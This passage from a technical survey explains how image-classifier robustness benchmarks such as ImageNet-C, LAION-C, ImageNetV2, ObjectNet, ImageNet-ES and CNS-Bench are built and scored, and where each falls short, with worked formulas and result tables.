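The same paper introduced ImageNet-P, which measures whether a model keeps its answer while the picture changes very slightly. Each test item is a sequence of more than 30 frames that starts from a clean photograph. In one kind of sequence the picture slides sideways by a pixel per frame, and in others it brightens, tilts, rotates or changes size. There are ten kinds in all. Take $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, and write $x_{i,j}$ for frame $j$ of sequence $i$. The *flip probability* is the share of neighbouring frames on which the model gives different answers:

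$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac{\text{number of pairs }(i,j)\text{ with }j\geq 2\text{ and }f(x_{i,j})\neq f(x_{i,j-1})}{m\,(n-1)}.$$

The frames in a noise sequence don't follow from one another, so the tester compares each frame with the clean one instead of the frame before it. A classifier's *flip rate* is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's. In the sequences where the image changes size, ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time and AlexNet 23.5%, so ResNet-18's flip rate was 66%.

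The flip rate measures how consistent predictions are from frame to frame, so the program that always answers "teapot" also gets a perfect score here. The flip rate also does not depend on when a flip happens. In a sequence of 31 frames, a model that switches from "terrier" to "teapot" at the second frame and stays there has a flip probability of 1 in 30, and so does a model that switches at the last frame. The flip rate is a good measure of flicker, which matters to anyone running a classifier on video, but it should be reported with an accuracy figure.

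### Severity and visibility

A severity level is a setting in a program and doesn't measure how much a viewer can still see. Severity 3 of fog isn't comparable to severity 3 of brightness. Even within one corruption, the same amount of noise may barely affect a large toucan against the sky and completely hide an insect in the grass. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their range as "negligible to pulverizing". Dividing a classifier's errors by AlexNet's adjusts for how difficult each corruption is for one old network, but not for how difficult it is for people.

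The strongest settings cause the most trouble because they can hide the object completely and contribute a large share of the score. In the invented example, severity 5 contributed 60 of the 185 points in model A's sum, nearly a third of its corruption error. The mCE alone doesn't show how much of the error came from pictures that nobody could identify.

Reporting accuracy at each severity separately lets readers discount the top one. Testers can also use fewer levels, as Wei and colleagues did by using only severities 2 and 4. But only an experiment with people can establish which altered images they still recognise, and the five severities may not cover the full range of changes under which they can do so.

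### When the training images resemble the test

*Data augmentation* means randomly altering training images so that the model learns from more varied pictures. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still lists it as a dominant way of making models robust to corruption. Augmentation also creates a loophole in the rule against training on the 15 test corruptions, because a developer can leave them all out and still train on alterations that look very similar.

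Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed this first with a small experiment in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, each with one type of augmentation, and tested them on motion blur, which none had trained on. Augmentations that changed colours didn't help, but those that moved or warped the image helped considerably. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of an image, and a stack of slightly shifted copies looks much like a blur.

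They then measured the resemblance. They passed images through a trained network before and after a transformation $t$, and recorded the average change in the network's last layer of internal numbers, $\phi(t)$. Two transformations with similar $\phi$ affect the network in similar ways. Their *minimal sample distance* between an augmentation scheme and a corruption takes the single closest of many sampled augmentations $a$:

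$$d=\min_{a}\big\lVert \phi(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[\phi(c)]\big\rVert .$$

They measured distance using the closest sample rather than the average because a network can learn a corruption from rare examples. When they mixed impulse noise and motion blur in training, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. Across 512 augmentation schemes, a smaller distance went with a lower error for most of the 15 corruptions. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of them, with brightness among the exceptions.

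To test how much of the progress on ImageNet-C would carry over to other corruptions, they built a second test set, ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"). They wrote 30 new corruptions, including sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns, and kept the ten that were least like the originals by their measure. They also adjusted the severities until a ResNet-50 with standard training found the new set about as hard as the old one, so that a harder test would not explain a worse score. The figures below are average errors, not divided by AlexNet's.

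| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, cut the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 points on the new set. DeepAugment and AugMix, which apply a much wider variety of changes, together kept more than half of their gain. So augmentation did have some general benefit, but less than the ImageNet-C results suggested. Five robust models that relied mainly on other methods showed no consistent decline.

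Mintun and colleagues propose splitting corruptions into development and test sets, as with any other data, so that the types in the test set don't resemble the ones used for tuning. The four spare corruptions that come with ImageNet-C are too similar to the main 15 to serve this purpose. To apply this split, a tester needs to know which augmentations a model's developers used, and should ask before comparing scores.

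### Fog that thickens with distance

Most ImageNet-C programs ignore depth. Motion blur, for example, is applied equally to a fence post beside the road and a mountain behind it, whereas in a real photograph taken from a moving car, the post would smear and the mountain would stay fairly sharp. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt several corruptions using the distance from the camera to each point in the scene.

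Fog shows the idea most simply. Let $R(x)$ be the clean colour at pixel $x$, $A$ the colour of the fog, $d(x)$ the distance to whatever the pixel shows and $\beta$ the thickness of the fog. The foggy colour is

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}.$$

If $\beta$ is 0.02 per metre, a car 10 metres away keeps $e^{-0.2}$, or 82%, of its own colour, and a house 100 metres away keeps $e^{-2}$, or 14%. To imitate an out-of-focus lens, the program cuts the scene into layers by distance, keeps one sharp, blurs each of the others according to its distance from that layer, and recombines them. For motion blur, it turns the picture into a cloud of points in space, moves a virtual camera through it and combines the views.

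ImageNet photographs come without distances, so Kar and colleagues estimated them with a neural network called MiDaS. To check this substitution, they used scenes with known distances and found that a test model's errors on images built from estimated distances correlated at 0.79 with its errors on images built from true ones. They also compared their focus effects with versions made in Adobe After Effects, a commercial program that gives realistic results but takes a lot of manual work. The model's errors on the two sets correlated at 0.80, and flat blur matched the After Effects images less well. Both checks used a model that estimates the orientation of surfaces, not one that names objects, so they are only indirect evidence about classifiers.

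Kar and colleagues also tried to make severities comparable. Where a 3D corruption had a 2D counterpart in ImageNet-C, they adjusted its strength until both versions left images equally similar to their originals on average. They measured similarity with SSIM, a formula that compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images. This is better than an arbitrary setting, but SSIM doesn't account for where the labelled object is. Blurring the object makes recognition much harder than blurring only the wall behind it, even though both can give the same SSIM value.

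On the resulting test set, ImageNet-3DCC, models rank in broadly the same order as on ImageNet-C, with some exceptions. A network trained with learned noise beat one trained with AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two performed about equally on ImageNet-3DCC. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix also helped much more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-3DCC. A developer choosing between these methods by their ImageNet-C scores would have overestimated the benefit on more realistic images.

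### LAION-C and distortions the web doesn't contain

ImageNet-C tested models on unfamiliar conditions because the ImageNet training photographs were mostly clean. Many current models are trained on billions of web images, where blurred, grainy, foggy and over-compressed pictures are common. Li and colleagues searched LAION, a very large public collection of web images, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found matching pictures. A web-trained model may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because it saw similar images in training, even if no one broke the training rule.

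Their answer, LAION-C, uses six distortions that they designed to be too strange to occur on the web in any number:

- *Mosaic* replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of a similar colour, using from 4 × 4 tiles at the lowest level to 28 × 28 at the highest.
- *Vertical lines* redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- *Glitched* shifts blocks of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
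- *Luminance checkerboard* makes neighbouring squares much lighter and darker.
- *Geometric shapes* covers the picture with up to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
- *Stickers* scatters up to 1,200 small patches from other photographs over it.

The five levels were set so that at the highest, either people or a mid-sized network did no better than guessing, which ties the scale at least partly to what people can see. The tests are severe even at the first level. Stickers cover 66% of the object on average at that level and 92% at the fifth.

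The table shows accuracy on the 16 broad classes, averaged over the levels. EVA-G is a large network trained on web data, and GPT-4o is a multimodal language model that OpenAI released in 2024.

| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8% | 53.6% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 45.4% | 65.1% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 54.1% |
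| ResNet-50 | 28.0% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 19.9% |
| Best person | 58.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 55.2% |
| Average person | 50.8% | 43.6% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 47.0% |

No participant saw all six distortions, so the "best person" row combines results from several people. The models' lead comes from the three distortions on the right. One of these is the checkerboard, where the models may be able to process the dark and light squares separately. The best person still did better than every model on mosaics.

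Models with similar accuracy to people also failed on different images. Li and colleagues measured this with *error consistency*. If $p_o$ is the share of images on which a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share one would expect by chance given their accuracies, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

If a model is right on 70% of images and a person on 60%, by chance they would both be right on 42% and both wrong on 12%, so $p_e$ is 54%. If they are in fact both right or both wrong on 70% of images, $\kappa$ is $16/46$, or 0.35. On LAION-C, $\kappa$ was mostly below about 0.4, where 1 would mean that the model and the person failed on exactly the same images. A model can therefore match people's accuracy against the fixed labels and still misclassify many images that people find easy.

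LAION-C separates models much better than the older sets. Among nine models trained on LAION images, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other common test sets. Across 40 models, Kendall's rank correlation between ImageNet-C and LAION-C was 0.66, which means that the two sets rank roughly one pair of models in six in opposite orders.

It is harder to say how much of this comes from novelty. Li and colleagues argue that LAION-C is further from web images than ImageNet-C is, because models score lower on it and because a standard measure of distance between image collections puts it at about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. But heavier damage of a familiar kind would also lower scores and could increase that distance. Mintun and colleagues controlled for this by matching the difficulty of their two sets for a plainly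 trained network, but LAION-C has no such control. Its images are hard for current models, and their novelty is only one plausible reason.

Realism also conflicts with novelty, because a realistic corruption has probably already appeared on the web. A tester who wants to know whether a model will work in fog should use the most realistic fog possible, even if the model was trained on foggy images. LAION-C, which includes unrealistic distortions such as mosaics made of other photographs, is more suitable for estimating how a model will handle corruptions nobody anticipated. It will stay useful for that only if developers keep its distortions out of their training data, as Li and colleagues ask.

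### The best scores on ImageNet-C

Published ImageNet-C scores are often hard to compare, because many papers leave out the mCE or calculate something else. The survey by Wang and colleagues ran a large set of networks through one procedure, with AlexNet as the baseline throughout:

| Network | Clean accuracy | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, ImageNet-C̄ | mCE, ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 61.7% |
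| MaxViT-B | 84.9% | 46.5% | 39.5% | 49.4% |
| VOLO-D5 | 86.1% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 43.4% |
| BEiTv2-L | 87.4% | 28.6% | 25.5% | 33.5% |

BEiTv2-L had the lowest mCE on ImageNet-C, well under half of ResNet-50's score in 2019. It classified 77.8% of the corrupted images correctly, about ten points lower than its accuracy on clean images. It also led on the other two sets, so its advantage is probably not specific to the original 15 corruptions. Relying on one set is still risky, since the two networks in the middle of the table change order. VOLO-D5 beats MaxViT-B on ImageNet-C but loses to it on ImageNet-C̄.

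Self-supervised models have since joined the leaders. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the best ImageNet-C robustness of the networks in its comparison, which includes the image-text model SigLIP 2. The developers left the network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, using the ImageNet labels. For models like this one, trained on web-scale collections, the score reflects both general robustness and earlier exposure to noise and blur.

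### From computed corruptions to real cameras

Wei and colleagues tested whether computed corruptions predict how classifiers handle changes in real camera conditions. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that other researchers had displayed on a screen or printed, then photographed again under many different conditions. They also made 18 altered copies of each original, using nine computed corruptions at two severities, and ran 44 classifiers on all the images.

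For each classifier, they took the clean photographs it had classified correctly and ranked them by the probability it gave the right class, averaged over the 18 altered copies. The photographs with the lowest averages should be the most fragile. Under mild conditions, checking the 20% with the lowest averages found 67% of the failures on re-photographed screens and 45% of those on re-photographed prints. Checking a random 20% would find about 20%. Ranking by the classifier's confidence in the clean image, which requires no altered copies, found 58% for screens and 36% for prints.

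Computed corruptions therefore help predict which photographs will fail. Their scores reflect the particular image, not just its class, because the ranking got worse when Wei and colleagues swapped the scores between photographs of the same class. But the scores beat plain confidence by only nine points in each case, and more than half of the failures on prints were among photographs that the corruptions had ranked as safer.

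## Collecting or generating new images: viewpoint, lighting, style and setting

A program that alters an existing photograph can blur a chair or cover it in fog, but it can't show the chair from underneath, move it into a bathroom or turn it into embroidery. Testing these changes requires new images, which lack the matching original and ready-made label that an altered photograph has. In a new photograph, the object, background and photographer usually change along with the property being tested, and someone has to decide what the picture shows.

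### Repeating the ImageNet collection

A tester can also collect new images without any deliberate shift, to see whether a model stays as accurate on more pictures of the same kind. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and three colleagues repeated the process used to create the ImageNet validation set and called the new set ImageNetV2.

They searched Flickr again for photographs uploaded in a similar period and showed the candidates to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48. As in the original collection, each worker clicked on the images that contained a given class. The share of workers who click on an image is its *selection frequency*. At least ten workers saw each image, and the grids included some of the original validation images, so the team could measure selection frequency for both old and new images. For each class they picked ten new images whose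 selection frequencies had the same distribution as those of the originals. They then removed wrongly labelled images by hand. The finished set has 10,000 images.

Accuracy typically fell by 11 to 14 points. The best network in 2019 fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. These drops are too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point.

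Overuse of the validation set does not appear to explain the lower accuracy on the new photographs. Researchers had tuned their networks on the same 50,000 images for years, so the networks might have fit those images rather than the task. If so, the newest networks, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have gained little on the new photographs. Instead, each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old images came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones, and the networks ranked in almost the same order on both sets.

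The other suspect was difficulty. The team drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, changing only the rule for choosing among them:

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread as the validation set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

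The team had checked the labels in all three sets, yet accuracy differed by 14 points between the first and the last. So a score against fixed labels depends heavily on how obvious those labels are to people, even when every label is right. But this doesn't explain why accuracy was 12 points lower on the first set than on the original validation images. The original images had an average selection frequency of 71%, and the labels in the first set seemed to be slightly more obvious than theirs.

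### What ten votes per image can hide

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) attributed most of the accuracy drop on ImageNet-v2 to the matching step. Ten votes per image give only a rough estimate of how many people would accept a label, and the errors in these estimates do not cancel out.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a pool of fresh Flickr images contains 1,000 doubtful pictures that 60% of people would accept and 100 clear ones that 90% would accept. A team asks ten workers about each picture and keeps those with nine or ten votes. About 74 clear pictures and 46 doubtful ones pass. If the team instead starts with a collection that someone has already cleaned, containing 1,000 clear pictures and 100 doubtful ones, about 741 pass, of which about five are doubtful. The pictures in both selections have similar vote counts,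 but doubtful ones make up well over a third of the first selection and less than 1% of the second.

Engstrom and colleagues also worked out the size of the effect in a simple model. Let $s$ be an image's true selection frequency, $n$ the number of workers who vote on it, and $p_{\text{orig}}$ and $p_{\text{pool}}$ the distributions of $s$ in the original set and in the fresh pool. If both are beta distributions (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), with parameters $(\alpha+1,\beta)$ and $(\alpha,\beta)$, the matched set has the distribution

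$$p_{\text{new}}(s)=\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{orig}}(s)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{pool}}(s).$$

With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, the new set is 71% like the original and 29% like the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, the unfiltered pool's share falls to 9%, but no finite number of workers reduces it to zero.

They then showed each image in both sets to 40 new workers. The original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7%. Both figures are higher than before, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and screened the workers, but the order had reversed, and the new images were in fact the less obvious ones. When they used the new votes to reweight ImageNetV2 to match the original set, the average accuracy drop shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. Correcting for the noise that remains even with 40 votes reduced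 it to 4.6 points by one method and 3.6 ± 1.5 by another. The bias also appears in the votes that Recht's team had collected. When Engstrom and colleagues matched the sets using five of those votes per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 points to 14.

Nobody knows what causes the remaining few points of the accuracy drop. The correction doesn't account for some workers clicking more readily than others. The validation images have also passed two rounds of judging, several years apart, while the new ones have passed only one. Some overuse of the validation set is possible too. After the correction, each point gained on the old images came with 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new ones, so the results no longer support the argument that newer networks gain extra on fresh images. The correction does establish that most of the drop came from choosing less obvious pictures. A tester who repeats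 a collection should gather many votes per image and use fresh votes to check whether the match worked.

### Photographing objects to order

ImageNetV2 uses photographs that people posted online, which mostly show chairs upright and from the front. To avoid such biases, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* by paying Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes. A worker chose an object from a list of ten and was randomly assigned one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. An animation on the worker's phone showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning from its normal position to the required one, and the worker then lined the object up with the box on the screen. Workers saw no example pictures, because these might have steered them towards typical-looking objects.

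Nearly 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and 50,000 remained after checking. In 23% of the submissions, the worker had photographed a picture on a screen instead of a real object. The set has 313 classes of household items that a person can safely pick up and move. Barbu and colleagues forbid training on the images, and they put a one-pixel red border around each so that anyone can trace copies that end up in a training set.

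The label comes from the instruction given to the worker before the photograph is taken. The checkers rejected only images that clearly broke the rules, because a stricter check would have favoured objects that people find easy to recognise. Some objects are therefore very hard to recognise, such as those photographed from an angle that hides their shape. Barbu and colleagues trust these labels because workers either followed the instructions almost perfectly or got nearly every photograph wrong. In a preliminary test, seven people reported which objects were in each scene, and their answers matched the labels about 95% of the time.

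Of the dataset's 313 classes, 113 also exist in ImageNet, and *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) counts 18,574 images in them. On these classes, six networks published between 2012 and 2018 were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 classified 29% of the images correctly.

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the factors they varied. For ResNet-152, they report gaps between the best and worst settings of about 15 points for background (the room), 20 for rotation and 15 for camera angle. These gaps are inflated because they ranked the settings separately within each class and then averaged over classes, so whichever room happened to do well in a class counted as its best room. A class has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room. If a network is right 29% of the time regardless of the room, the best of four rooms will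 beat the worst by about 15 points on average, just by chance. The gap would be smaller for classes that the network nearly always gets right or wrong. The overall drop doesn't depend on this calculation, but the breakdown is weak evidence about how much each factor contributed.

Clutter is another possible cause. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, argues that Barbu and colleagues should have cropped each image to the labelled object instead of giving the networks whole scenes containing several objects. A network that answers "table" for a teapot on a table is marked wrong, though it may have recognised the teapot too. Barbu and colleagues describe most of their objects as centred and many backgrounds as fairly clear, so clutter probably doesn't account for the whole loss. Unfamiliarity with the style of the photographs probably doesn't either. When Barbu and colleagues retrained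 the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet images from the shared classes, accuracy rose to 39% with eight images per class and only to 50% with 64. On eleven other datasets, eight images per class had added about 37 points.

### Changing the light and the camera settings

People photographing objects at home can't control light precisely. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, gave up real objects to gain that control. In a completely dark room, they displayed 2,000 photographs from a 200-class portion of ImageNet on a large screen, one at a time, and photographed the screen. They switched two ceiling lamps on or off and varied three camera settings:

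- *ISO* is the sensor's sensitivity. A high value brightens the picture and adds noise.
- *Shutter speed* sets how long light enters the camera. A long exposure is brighter but smears anything that moves.
- *Aperture* is the width of the lens opening. A wide one lets in more light but keeps less of the scene in focus.

The result, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images. The test portion comes from 1,000 of the original photographs. For each photograph and lamp state, the camera took 27 shots with manual settings and five with automatic exposure. The table gives the accuracy of four models, the last two of which were trained on very large web collections.

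| Model | Original photographs | Automatic exposure | All manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

Automatic exposure, which camera makers tune for human viewers, did worse than the average manual setting for eight of the eleven models tested. EfficientNet-B0 with the best manual setting was more accurate than OpenCLIP-h with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 120 times as many parameters. Baek and colleagues found the best setting by measuring accuracy on the test images, which requires labels that a camera in use doesn't have. In a follow-up, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) instead take several shots of a scene and use the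 one on which the model is most confident, which requires no labels.

Gains on computed corruptions do not always carry over to the real photographs in ImageNet-ES. Baek and colleagues added DeepAugment and AugMix, augmentation methods that do well on ImageNet-C, to the simpler augmentations used to train a ResNet-50. Accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.4% on ImageNet-C but fell slightly on ImageNet-ES, from 50.4% to 49.1%. Training on real photographs from the other half of ImageNet-ES, without computed changes to colour or texture, raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8%.

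Each shot keeps the label of the photograph on the screen. Three people checked that the shots lined up with the originals, but they did not test whether anyone could still recognise the object, and the researchers say some shots lost essential features. The average over manual settings therefore includes images much like the last frames of the darkened car. But leaving out every shot that people can't recognise might not be the right remedy. Looking through examples, Baek and colleagues noticed that some images from the settings where ResNet-50 did best were so pale that a person would struggle with them, while some from the settings where it did worst were easier to make out. They ran no experiment with people to measure how common this is.

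A screen produces its own light, so the lamps affect it less than they would affect a real object. The follow-up, ImageNet-ES Diverse, contains 192,000 photographs of printed pictures taken under six lighting arrangements. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes this as the more realistic test of room lighting. A print is still flat, though, so neither set shows how a lamp casts shadows across a solid object.

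### Drawings, new users and new hospitals

It is often easier to find images that already differ from the training set than to make them. The instructions for ImageNet told workers to avoid drawings and paintings, so these are an obvious choice. ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), has 30,000 artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, including cartoons, graffiti, embroidery and origami. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. It contains sketch-like images, with the same classes as the ImageNet validation set and about as many images. They suspected that networks relied more on surface texture, such as fur, than on overall shape, and a pencil sketch shows an object's shape without that texture.

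Early scores were very low. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) lists a top-1 accuracy of 12.04% on ImageNet-Sketch for an AlexNet with ordinary training. Training with random filters that scramble local texture raised the paper's own AlexNet from 10.28% to 18.09%. This supports the suspicion about texture, but the network still misclassified more than four in five sketches, so it clearly had other problems too. A much later ResNet-50, tested in *CNS-Bench*, scored 80.15% on the validation set and 27.34% on ImageNet-R.

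These sets measure the effect of changing the whole source of images, not just their style. A cartoon fox may have huge eyes, stand on two legs and face the viewer, and *CNS-Bench* points out that ImageNet-R includes large changes in shape and perspective. Results also depend on a labeling convention, usually that a drawing of a fox counts as a fox. Most people would accept that, but "comic book" is also an ImageNet class, and a network that gives that answer for a page of cartoon foxes isn't obviously wrong.

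VizWiz-Classification contains photos that blind people took, often to find out what an object was, and that sighted annotators later labelled. Many are blurred or badly lit, or cut off part of the object. These photos are much closer to what an app for blind users would receive than images with computed blur, because the faults occur together and in their natural proportions. But when several faults occur together, a low score doesn't show which one caused the errors.

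*WILDS* (2020) collects shifts that arise when an organisation uses a trained model in a new place. One of its datasets, iWildCam, contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. The test photographs come from cameras that supplied no training images, so a model can't identify deer in them just by recognising a particular fallen tree where deer usually appeared in training.

Another dataset in the collection, Camelyon17, contains image patches of lymph node tissue, which the model must classify as with or without tumour. The tissue comes from five hospitals, and earlier work suggests that they differ mainly in how they stain it. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that each patch is 96 by 96 pixels and counts as tumour if pathologists marked any pixel in its central 32 by 32 region. The training set has 302,436 patches from 30 slides at three hospitals. The standard test set has 33,560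 patches from the same 30 slides, and the shifted one has 85,054 patches from ten slides at another hospital.

This design makes the fall in accuracy hard to interpret. The standard test patches come from slides that the model trained on, so testing on the new hospital also means testing on unfamiliar slides and patients. A tester could separate the effect of the new hospital from the effect of new slides and patients by also holding back some slides from the training hospitals. Even with 85,054 patches, ten unusual slides could shift the result considerably.

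Fixed-label scoring is easier to justify for this dataset than for any of the others, because the dye doesn't change whether tissue contains a tumour, and the labels come from specialists rather than from non-specialists looking at a small patch of the tissue.

### Rendering objects in unusual poses

ObjectNet changes the object's pose, the room and the object itself all at once, but computer graphics can change the pose alone. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) describes an image set that does this, built from 3D models of objects. The researchers first placed each model in a natural pose, aligned with a background, then rotated it about each of three axes. They also made 180 images per object with random rotations about all three axes at once, against a plain grey background. As a control, they kept the object still and rotated only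 the background, in steps of two degrees.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) removes the background and shows the same object upright and rotated. Any difference in accuracy between the two must then come from the rotation, and a model can't use a kitchen background to identify a kettle. The label comes from the 3D model, so the object's identity is certain, although a person may not recognise it from every angle.

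The researchers used a network, EfficientNet, to find difficult poses, and half of the rotated images are ones it got wrong. This biases the comparison against networks, so they also report results separately for the half that EfficientNet got right. Test sets such as ImageNet-A apply a similar selection rule to every image. Rendering also requires a good 3D model for each class, and some changes, such as falling snow, are hard to render convincingly.

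### Generating shifts of increasing strength

Image generators can produce images of almost any class in almost any style without a 3D model. Most test sets made with them compare an ordinary picture with a fully shifted one, such as a fox and a fox in heavy snow. *CNS-Bench* instead increases shifts such as snow gradually.

It uses Stable Diffusion, a *diffusion model*, which produces an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps, guided by a text prompt. For each class and each shift, the researchers trained a small set of extra weights called a LoRA adapter. If $\theta$ stands for the generator's own weights and $\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$ for the adapter, the modified generator has the weights

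$$\theta^{*}=\theta+s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}},$$

where the scale $s$ sets the strength of the shift. At $s=0$ the fox stands in an ordinary scene, and as $s$ rises the snow deepens. The adapter is off for the first quarter of the steps, when the generator settles the layout, so the fox mostly keeps its position and outline. There are 14 shifts, eight of style (such as cartoon, tattoo and plush toy) and six of weather or air (such as fog and sandstorm). The finished set covers 100 ImageNet classes at six scales from 0 to 2.5, with 192,168 images.

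A strong adapter can make the object unrecognisable as well as change the setting. If the fox turns into a white mound, scoring a model against "fox" is meaningless. The researchers call these images *out-of-class* and built an automatic filter to remove them, using human judgements to design and test it.

They began with 24,000 images with snow or cartoon style and dropped those whose unshifted version was already poor, which left about 18,000. They accepted an image without human review if DINOv2 and one of three other classifiers named the right class and the image also matched its text description well. Two people annotated each of the remaining 2,700 or so images. If either marked the class as absent, the image counted as out-of-class. Otherwise, it counted as in class if at least one of them marked the class "clearly present" rather than "partly present". All 2,966 images at scale 0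 counted as in class, but only 2,110 of their shifted versions did at scale 2.5.

The automatic filter then makes four comparisons. Two measure how well the image matches a text, one naming the class alone and the other naming the class with the shift. The other two measure how much the image still resembles its unshifted version, each using a different network. The filter removes an image that fails at least two of the four. Tested against the human labels, it removed 88% of the out-of-class images and 12% of the good ones. An earlier method that used only text matching removed 90% and 36%. The good images it removed were mostly hard ones, so classifiers looked more robust than they were. Finally, two people checked each of 300 random images from the finished set and found three that were out-of-class.

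People never saw the images that classifiers found easy, so the process can miss faulty ones among them. If a cartoon has lost every recognizable feature of a fox but classifiers still answer "fox" because of the forest behind it, the image stays in the benchmark and the answer counts as correct. Bartoldson and colleagues' correction for CIFAR-10 had the same problem. The final check suggests that such images are rare, although its participants knew which class to look for. The filter also relies on CLIP and DINOv2, which may give a small advantage to the benchmarked models from those two families.

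The researchers tested more than 40 classifiers. The table shows the accuracy of five of them, averaged over the 14 shifts.

| Classifier | Scale 0 | Scale 1 | Scale 1.5 | Scale 2 | Scale 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| DINOv2-L | 92% | 92% | 91% | 89% | 86% |
| DeiT3-B | 91% | 90% | 88% | 84% | 79% |
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| CLIP ViT-L | 87% | 87% | 86% | 85% | 82% |

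ConvNeXt-B performs best of the five models when there is no shift and CLIP ViT-L performs worst, but CLIP ViT-L is ahead of ConvNeXt-B at the largest shift. At scale 1, the models perform almost as well as they do on unshifted images. This doesn't show that they cope well with the shift, because people could clearly identify the intended shift in only 24% of images at scale 1, compared with 84% at scale 2.5.

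The ranking of models also depends on the type of shift. With painting style, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other models at low scales but more at high ones, whereas with cartoon style the same models kept the same ranking at every scale. Averaging over shifts and scales hides these changes.

Gradual shifts also make it possible to find each image's *failure point*, the smallest scale at which classifier $f$ gives a wrong answer. If $X(S)$ is the image at scale $S$ and $c$ its class, the failure point is

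$$s_{\text{fail}}=\min\{S : f(X(S))\neq c\}.$$

Failures under snow increased gradually as the scale rose, whereas many of those under cartoon style occurred at a scale of about 1.5. The researchers suggest that classifiers may start predicting "comic book" at that scale, in which case some of the failures are disputes about which label is correct.

It is uncertain how well generated weather stands in for real weather. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ten classes from OOD-CV, a dataset of real photographs. It scored around 95% on generated snow, rain and fog up to scale 1.5, but 68.4% on 500 real photographs of bad weather. They attributed the difference to other faults in the real photographs, such as noise and objects partly out of view. Generated snow may also be easier to classify than real snow, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations. The generator also has biases.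 If it tends to change the background or the animal's posture whenever it adds snow, a classifier's error may have little to do with the snow.

### Matching the method to the question

The methods differ in how well they isolate a cause, how closely they resemble real use and who decides the label.

| Question | Method | Test sets | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does accuracy hold on new photographs of the same kind? | Repeat the original collection | ImageNetV2 | Workers who accept or reject a proposed class |
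| Does the model depend on usual poses and rooms? | Photograph objects to order | ObjectNet | The instruction to the photographer, with a lenient check |
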